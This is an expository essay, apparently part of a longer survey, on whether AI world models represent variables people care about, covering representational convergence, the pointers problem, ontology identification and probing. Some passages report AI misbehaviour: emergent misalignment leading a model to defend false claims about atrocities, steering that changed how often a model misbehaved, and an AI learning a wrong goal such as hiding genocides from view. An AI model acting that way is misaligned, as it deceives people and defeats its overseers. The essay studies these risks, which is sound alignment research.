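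In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues disputed part of this in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* They pointed out that the neighbour test ignores distances while CKA depends on them, so the comparison had confused the effect of scale with the effect of using distances. For a large-scale test that also ignores distances, they joined all the items into one network with the smallest possible total link length, then counted the links that two models shared. After the same correction, agreement still rose with capability, but it weakened at both scales when they also required the link lengths to match. Their large-scale test is still partly local, though, because it always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the total.

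### Similar geometry and the same grain

Neither of these studies shows at what level of detail the models agree. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by drawing each item's nearest neighbours from larger collections. The ten nearest of 1,024 images are the nearest 1 per cent, and may share little with the original beyond a broad category. The ten nearest of 15 million have to resemble it much more closely. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5 per cent of neighbours in a collection of 1,024 items, but only 0.8 per cent in one of 15 million. Pairs of vision models, or of language models, still shared between 35 and 62 per cent in the larger collections. When the researchers kept the neighbourhood at 1 per cent of the collection, agreement between vision and language models stayed steady as the collection grew.

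So the models agree on broad categories but not on detail. For a photograph of a car, the vision model's closest match might be another car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make. The "local" agreement that survived Gröger's correction is coarse by this standard. Koepke and colleagues also found that, among recent language models, higher scores on reasoning tests no longer come with closer agreement with vision models. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) reports that agreement between vision and language models is up to twice as high for images on which vision models agree with each other.

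The theory of natural latents predicts something like this, because a short caption seldom mentions a car's pose. Pose therefore can't be part of a natural latent over the image and its caption, whereas "car" can. It is harder to explain why longer captions help so little. Koepke and colleagues used an AI model to write descriptions of up to 500 words, and agreement stopped improving at between 100 and 250 words, while it was still well below the agreement between two vision models.

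But these tests measure how large a network makes each difference, not whether it records the difference. Suppose two networks both represent the greenhouse's heater and worker exactly, but one spreads the heater's two values far apart and the other does the same for the worker's health. The nearest state to a is then b in the first network and c in the second, so their geometry differs although their grain is the same. Conversely, two networks can agree closely on a small, varied set of items even if only one records fine distinctions. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a review, argues for a shared organization of meaning across text, images, sound and brain signals, but leaves open whether the agreement reflects the structure of meaning or is a by-product of training.

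Models of matter should be a favourable case for convergence, because the same physical laws govern everything they describe. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take chemical formulas written as text, and others take the positions of atoms in space. The better a model predicted the energy of a material, the more its representation resembled that of the best model. The study predates Gröger's correction, but its main measure compares neighbourhoods, and such measures held up well under the correction.

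Edamadaka and colleagues also estimated how many independent dimensions each model uses, which is closer to a measure of grain. They found about five for a set of small molecules and eight to ten for more varied structures, with fairly little difference between models. Models that use the same number of variables may still use different ones, just as the heater and worker descriptions of the greenhouse each have one variable, but not the same one.

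On structures unlike their training data, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information. This similarity meant that they had all lost the same details, so convergence on its own is poor evidence that a model has learned the right variables. Training data influenced a model's representation more than architecture did. Models with similar training data could therefore converge on a level of detail that reflects the data set more than the physics.

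### Shared information that may go unused

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) asked whether language models that represent a problem similarly also solve it similarly. They gave 16 models 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They split each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict from the activations whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

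Usama and Chang did not apply Gröger's correction, so their similarity scores are probably too high. Width alone is unlikely to explain the drop, since a model's layers are equally wide before and after the split. The models were slightly more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). In mathematics, they were instead more alike on easy problems (0.89) than on hard ones (0.76). Usama and Chang suggest that few methods lead to the right answer in arithmetic, so successful models have to work in similar ways, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

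Their most awkward result for the Platonic hypothesis is that untrained models were more similar to each other than trained ones, with average similarities of 0.864 and 0.612. In the neighbour test, untrained models had 59 per cent of neighbours in common and trained models 44 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent expected by chance. Untrained networks therefore arrange the questions in similar ways, presumably because the questions resemble each other in wording and format. Some of the agreement between trained models may have the same cause and have little to do with learning about the world.

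A variable can also be present in a network without affecting what the network does. Usama and Chang trained a classifier to predict one model's correct answers from its activations, then applied it to another model. It was right 66 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9 per cent from always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed this information from the models' activations, between 1.5 and 5.5 per cent of answers changed, depending on which questions they used. This is only modest evidence that the models don't use the information, because the signal was weak to begin with. But it illustrates why the causal view requires interventions, since reading a variable from a network doesn't show that the network uses it.

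In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The model's activations for the seven days form a loop in calendar order. When the researchers moved the activations along the loop from one day to another, the model's answers passed through the days in between. When they moved the activations in a straight line across the loop, the answers jumped between non-adjacent days. So the answers depend on the whole loop, not just on seven separate points. The researchers found similar effects with months, letters and ages, and with an object's position in a video world model. Each experiment compared a model's activations with that same model's behaviour, so none shows that a different model would use the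 same loop.

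## Do the variables people care about survive?

Researchers could search a network for the days of the week because they knew what to look for and could check the answer. Alignment-relevant variables, the features of the world that an AI's goals or its overseers need to refer to, are harder to check. Whether a worker is in pain matters to people, but training data seldom record it directly, and a network can do well at many tasks without representing it.

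### Values concern things that people infer

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that people's values mostly concern latent variables, which people infer rather than observe. They want a friend to be happy, and seeing a smile is not enough because the friend could be faking it. They also care about things they will never learn, such as whether someone who went missing ten years ago lived happily afterward.

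An AI that learns from people's reactions can therefore learn the wrong goal. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a genocide that the pictures don't show, so the person ranks that world as highly as the others. If the pictures include news reports of mass graves, the person ranks that world low, and the AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would help only if they could predict what those actions would do. Watching how people behave doesn't solve the problem either, because the AI can't learn from their choices how much they value the happiness of strangers whom those choices never affect.

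The pointers problem is to work out which variable in the AI's own model, if any, corresponds to the one a person cares about. The AI could adopt the person's model, but it would then adopt that model's mistakes too. A better model may have no counterpart to the person's variable, as when someone sincerely wants ghosts to be happy. Wentworth expects many ordinary concepts to have counterparts. Trees, for example, follow a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, so even an alien could notice that examining one tree gives information about the next. But he offers no general way to find these counterparts.

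### Goals that outlive a theory

A model's ontology is the set of things and variables it uses to describe the world. If an agent later replaces its ontology, a goal stated in the old terms may no longer be defined. Researchers call this an ontological crisis. The ontology identification problem is how to keep the goal referring to the right things when the model changes.

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, illustrates the problem with an agent that has unlimited computing power and the single goal of making as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know chemistry but not nuclear physics, and build an agent that considers only universes made of indivisible atoms. No such universe matches ours, but the simplest one that fits the evidence from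 quantum experiments contains an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imagined universe outside that computer, and nobody can predict what it would do in ours.

The common-sense step is to redefine a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and gives no formula for it. It can also involve a value judgement. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than carbon-12, so someone has to decide whether it counts. Similarly, people who come to think of minds as made of parts have to decide how much a chimpanzee matters, since it has only some of those parts.

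A commenter on the article objects that the problem comes from the example itself. Nobody sensible would write a goal in terms of atoms by hand, and an agent that learned from experience what "programmer" means could relearn it the same way if its physics changed. This is a good argument against hand-written goals, but relearning works only if the original lessons separated the thing itself from its usual signs, and the genocide example puts that in doubt. Trouble is also more likely to come from a change in representation than from new physics. As the article points out, an agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new particles, and learned models change their internal representations throughout training.

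De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to carry a goal across such a change. A map φ gives, for each state of the new model, a probability for each state of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to. A second map, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse, goes the other way. If the maps are good, one can translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, translate back, and get nearly the same forecast as the new model gives. Let $T^x$ be a model's transition probabilities under action x and A its probabilities for what the agent will observe, with 0 for the old model and 1 for the new. The method looks for the maps that minimize

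$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi\big) + D\big(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi\big)$$

plus the same terms with the two models exchanged, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then learns that there are five. The best result from ten runs of a simple search matched the ends to the ends, and matched the new middle position to each of the two old middle positions with a probability of about one half. The right-hand end kept a utility of 1 and every other position got 0, as one would hope.

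De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and needs too much computation for large models. It also matches states only by their role in the model, which can be dangerous. In the greenhouse, a well worker has a 70 per cent chance of still being well an hour later, and an unwell worker has the same chance of still being unwell. Suppose the old and new models both contain only the worker's health, and neither predicts any observation that depends on it. Swapping "well" and "unwell" then makes the match no worse, so the method could turn the goal of keeping the worker well into the goal of keeping the worker unwell. In the corridor, the two ends look different to the agent, which prevents this mistake.

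### How a variable goes missing

No translation can recover a distinction that the new model doesn't make. The heater model of the greenhouse predicts the heater as well as the full model does, but it removes only 0.31 bits of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the worker's health, because that is all the information the two variables share.

Remembering how long the heater has been on would help a little. The chance that the worker is unwell rises from 50 per cent in the first hour to nearly 75 per cent after many hours, but the information increases only to about 0.33 bits. This memory doesn't improve forecasts of the heater, so a heater model doesn't need it. A monitor that reported "unwell" whenever the heater was on would be right 75 per cent of the time. But illness occurs only while the heater is on, and during those hours the monitor would report "unwell" whether the worker was ill or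 not.

A variable can also fall outside a model's boundary, where designers treat it as noise. *CausalDreamer* (2026) describes Denoised MDPs, a method that keeps only information that the agent can control and that affects the reward. The information it removes is usually something like a moving background. Later theory showed that an agent also needs the uncontrollable variables that affect its reward, but a model with this correction can still omit a bystander who has no effect on the reward. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that learn by maximizing their influence over what happens next. Their representations ignore anything that they can't control and that doesn't affect what they can control, which includes Wentworth's distant strangers.

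The agent's performance does not reveal such a gap. In a small simulation in *A Relative Ignorability Framework for Decision-Relevant Observability* (2025), an agent crossed a grid without observing a two-valued variable called "mode". Mode never changed the best action, and the agent earned an average of 9.79, close to the best possible. It would have earned the same score if mode had recorded whether someone nearby was hurt.

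A long time step can hide a variable that the model includes. If the worker faints for ten minutes at a random moment, an hourly check has a one in six chance of detecting it. Recording the average over the hour would capture every faint, but an ailment one sixth as severe that lasted the whole hour would give the same average.

Finally, the model may contain the variable in a form nobody can find. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that MuZero's internal state is useful for planning even if it can't be interpreted as a physical state, and some of the smallest possible models use negative weights, which can't be read as beliefs. Researchers usually search a network with a probe, a simple function trained to predict a chosen variable from the network's activations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that the function has to be simple because a complicated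 one could compute the variable itself, making the test trivial. Even with a simple probe, *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a high score is possible both when the variable is one of the main things the network represents and when it accounts for a tiny share of the variation in a very large set of features.

These are all failures to represent something real. They need different repairs from goals about things that don't exist, such as the happiness of ghosts. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, distinguishes more generally between changes in a model's level of detail, changes in context, and goals with no object, such as finding the sister of someone who has no sister.

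### What the rival criteria guarantee

Each view of how to choose a model's variables protects the worker's health under some condition.

| Criterion | A model keeps the worker's health if | A model can lose it if |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | Health helps to predict something the model already tracks | The model tracks only the heater |
| Relevance at a distance | Health gives information about distant places or later times | The worker faints and soon recovers |
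| Agreement between minds | Every part of the data reveals it | Only the wristband can detect the illness |
| Cause and effect | Changing it changes the chosen effect | The chosen effect is the heater's state an hour later |
| Task | It affects the reward | The reward depends only on the heater |
| Several levels of detail | At least one level includes it | A safety check consults only a level without it |

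None of these conditions depends on whether anyone cares about the worker. The task view comes closest, because whoever sets the reward can include a penalty for illness. But "value" in that theory means only expected reward.

*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) describes a stronger guarantee. An agent that keeps exact probabilities for every hidden state of the world, and knows how the world works, has enough information to calculate the best action for any reward defined on those states. This covers the worker's health only if the states include it, so someone still has to think to include it.

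The task doesn't completely determine which states a network treats as alike. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained two networks of the same design to navigate the same maze. One learned to estimate how much reward each action would bring, and it represented places similarly if they occupied equivalent positions in the maze. The other learned mainly by adjusting its choice of action directly, and it represented places similarly if they called for the same move. Both solved the maze, but their groupings barely overlap. Only 5 per cent of the pairs of places that share a best move are also equivalent in the maze's structure. An agent of the second kind might represent a healthy worker and an unwell one almost identically because it responds to both in the same way.

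### Reasons for optimism, and the evidence

Optimists argue that capable models will learn the variables people care about anyway. An ill worker moves more slowly and takes more breaks, so a model predicting the worker's behaviour will do better if it represents health. People often write about pain, fairness and danger, so a model trained on text learns those concepts too. And an agent that can achieve many different goals needs a detailed model, as Richens and colleagues proved for goals that refer to the states in question.

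There is good evidence that language models learn such concepts. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) summarizes work by Sofroniew and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that the model has internal representations of emotions such as fear and joy that work across many contexts, and that it has separate ones for the person speaking and the other person in a conversation. The model uses these representations, since changing them changed its preferences and how often it misbehaved.

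The most serious reply is that a model trained on records may learn to track what people report rather than what is true. In the greenhouse, a model trained on the worker's own reports would predict them best by representing whatever affects them as well as illness, such as whether the worker fears losing a day's pay. If someone asks it to forecast illness, it may forecast reported illness instead, which differs from actual illness when the worker has a reason to hide being ill.

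A health model shows how this happens with real data. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained a network, Delphi-2M, on the medical histories of 402,799 people in the UK Biobank, a large research database. It predicts more than 1,000 diseases, usually about as well as models built for a single disease. But some people's files lacked hospital records, and the network learned to use these gaps in its predictions. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicted rates about ten times higher for people whose files contained another hospital record. For septicaemia, a dangerous blood infection that hospitals diagnose in 93 per cent of cases, the predicted rate was eight times higher.

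Some of that difference is probably real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. Shmatko and colleagues conclude that part of it comes from how the database was assembled. The network was trained to predict the next entry in a file, which did not require separating these two causes. Testing it on new people from the same database would not reveal the problem, because their files have the same gaps.

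Language models seem to do better at separating what is true from what somebody says. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures, such as Darwin, and used a probe to measure whether it came to represent their mistaken beliefs as true. Ordinary false statements score 0 on the probe on average, and true ones score 1. After training on 300 answers in character, the model identified itself as the character 98 per cent of the time, but the score for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. When someone challenged those beliefs, the model defended them 14 per cent of the time. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave much more widely, raised the score for false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the misaligned model defended false claims 56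 per cent of the time.

So a model can play a character without changing its internal record of what is true, although some kinds of training change that record too. The probe may measure more than truth. The characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 after the role-play training, which implies that they scored about 0.38 before it, well above ordinary falsehoods. This may be because the probe partly responds to how often people have asserted something. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it may track a related property, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. If it does, an overseer using it to detect lies would have the most trouble with common misconceptions.

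A world model may not represent a variable clearly even when the task depends on it. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two models that had learned to simulate the Atari game Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The probes read the score almost perfectly, but they accounted for only 57 or 58 per cent of the variation in the ball's height. A probe on the raw image could also read the score, so that result is little evidence of what the models had learned. In Pong, which has a simpler picture, the probes accounted for at least 95 per cent of the variation in the ball's position. Zhang also found that pushing one model's activations further along a probe's direction changed its predictions more. This is weak evidence that the model uses the variable, since a large enough push in almost any direction might do the same.

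*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tested more directly whether earning reward teaches an agent the state of its world. Each task was a small machine that moves between hidden states as symbols arrive. The agent picked about half of the symbols, saw all of them, and received a reward if the machine finished in an approved state. In one task, the sequence had to contain an even number of 1s. The same kind of network learned the hidden state perfectly when researchers gave it the correct states during training, so it had enough capacity.

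Agents that learned only from the reward often failed. They did worst on machines where no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. On such a machine, an agent that loses track of the state can never catch up by waiting for a particular symbol. A probe could not recover the state to the required standard on 86 of 103 of these machines, and most of the agents on those 86 also earned little reward. This partly supports the optimists, because agents that earned high reward usually represented the hidden state. But reward in these tasks depended on the hidden state by design, so the experiment doesn't test variables that an agent can do perfectly well without, such as the worker's health under a heater reward.

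### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to make the model predict the missing variable too. Allchin tried a version of this on a five-state machine, using an extra signal that revealed the true state one time in ten and was random otherwise. The score below is how far the probe's accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the most common state.

| Training | Probe's advantage over guessing | Share of best possible reward |
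|---|---|---|
| Extra signal available | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Extra signal available, and the agent must predict it | 0.47 | 0.93 |

When the signal was pure noise, the advantage was only 0.14, so most of the improvement came from being able to observe the state. The prediction target also helped in episodes longer than those in training, raising the reward from 0.61 to 0.80 of the best possible. A prediction target can't supply information that the observations lack. For the greenhouse, this suggests that an occasional reliable medical check could help a lot, provided someone thinks to include it and the worker agrees. A target based on the worker's own reports would bring back the problem of hidden illness.

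Training on many tasks needs less foresight, because one of the tasks may happen to depend on the variable. *CausalDreamer* mentions a world model trained on 427 hours of recordings from 210 tasks, whose developers attribute its false predictions mainly to gaps in the data. But if none of those tasks depends on anyone's health, the model could still leave health out, just as it could after training on a single task. Each additional task also requires more data and computation, and designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to score.

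Keeping a finer model than the task needs protects variables that nobody has thought of yet. Agents in the Dreamer family do this by learning to reconstruct their observations, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes. But a finer model takes more capacity. In the greenhouse, the full state takes 1.5 bits and the heater 0.81, so protecting the worker nearly doubles what the model has to store. In a video of a real building, most of the extra detail would be wallpaper and shadows. Kim argues that reconstruction becomes a liability when it fills a limited model with detail that has no bearing on action. That is true for the task at hand, but if the task were badly chosen, the worker would also count as detail with no bearing on action.

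A finer model is no use to an overseer who can't read it. *Research Agenda*, a 2025 plan for building a world model without an agent attached, proposes compressing a large, varied body of data into a program that people can follow. The shortest such program should define its concepts in small steps, each simple given the ones before, so that a reader could learn even an unfamiliar ontology. The plan depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis, and its author has only preliminary ideas about how to divide the data into suitable sets, which is one of the plan's three main parts. Compression also favours patterns that recur. A lossless program would still contain a single recorded faint, but probably as an exception in a long list. It would define "faint" as a concept only if faints were common enough for the definition to save space.

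The remaining option is to let the AI choose its own ontology and translate. Besides de Blanc's maps, Arbital suggests identifying a variable as the cause of labelled examples. "Diamond" would then mean whatever caused a set of pictures labelled "diamond". For health, the examples might be a doctor's diagnoses. But a diagnosis has several causes, including the illness, the doctor's habits and the patient's willingness to speak up, and the AI has to pick the right one. When the possible causes would lead to different plans, Arbital recommends asking the programmers instead of acting on a mixture of them. This is sensible as long as the AI notices the ambiguity and can still identify the programmers after its ontology changes.

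The theory of natural latents gives conditions under which translation must succeed, but it is still far from applying to everyday values. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay from June 2026, says that researchers have not worked through enough concrete examples of different kinds of concept. Critch's boundaries would require less translation, because an AI could respect a person's boundary without a full account of what that person values. The AI would still need a variable for where the person is, which the heater model lacks.
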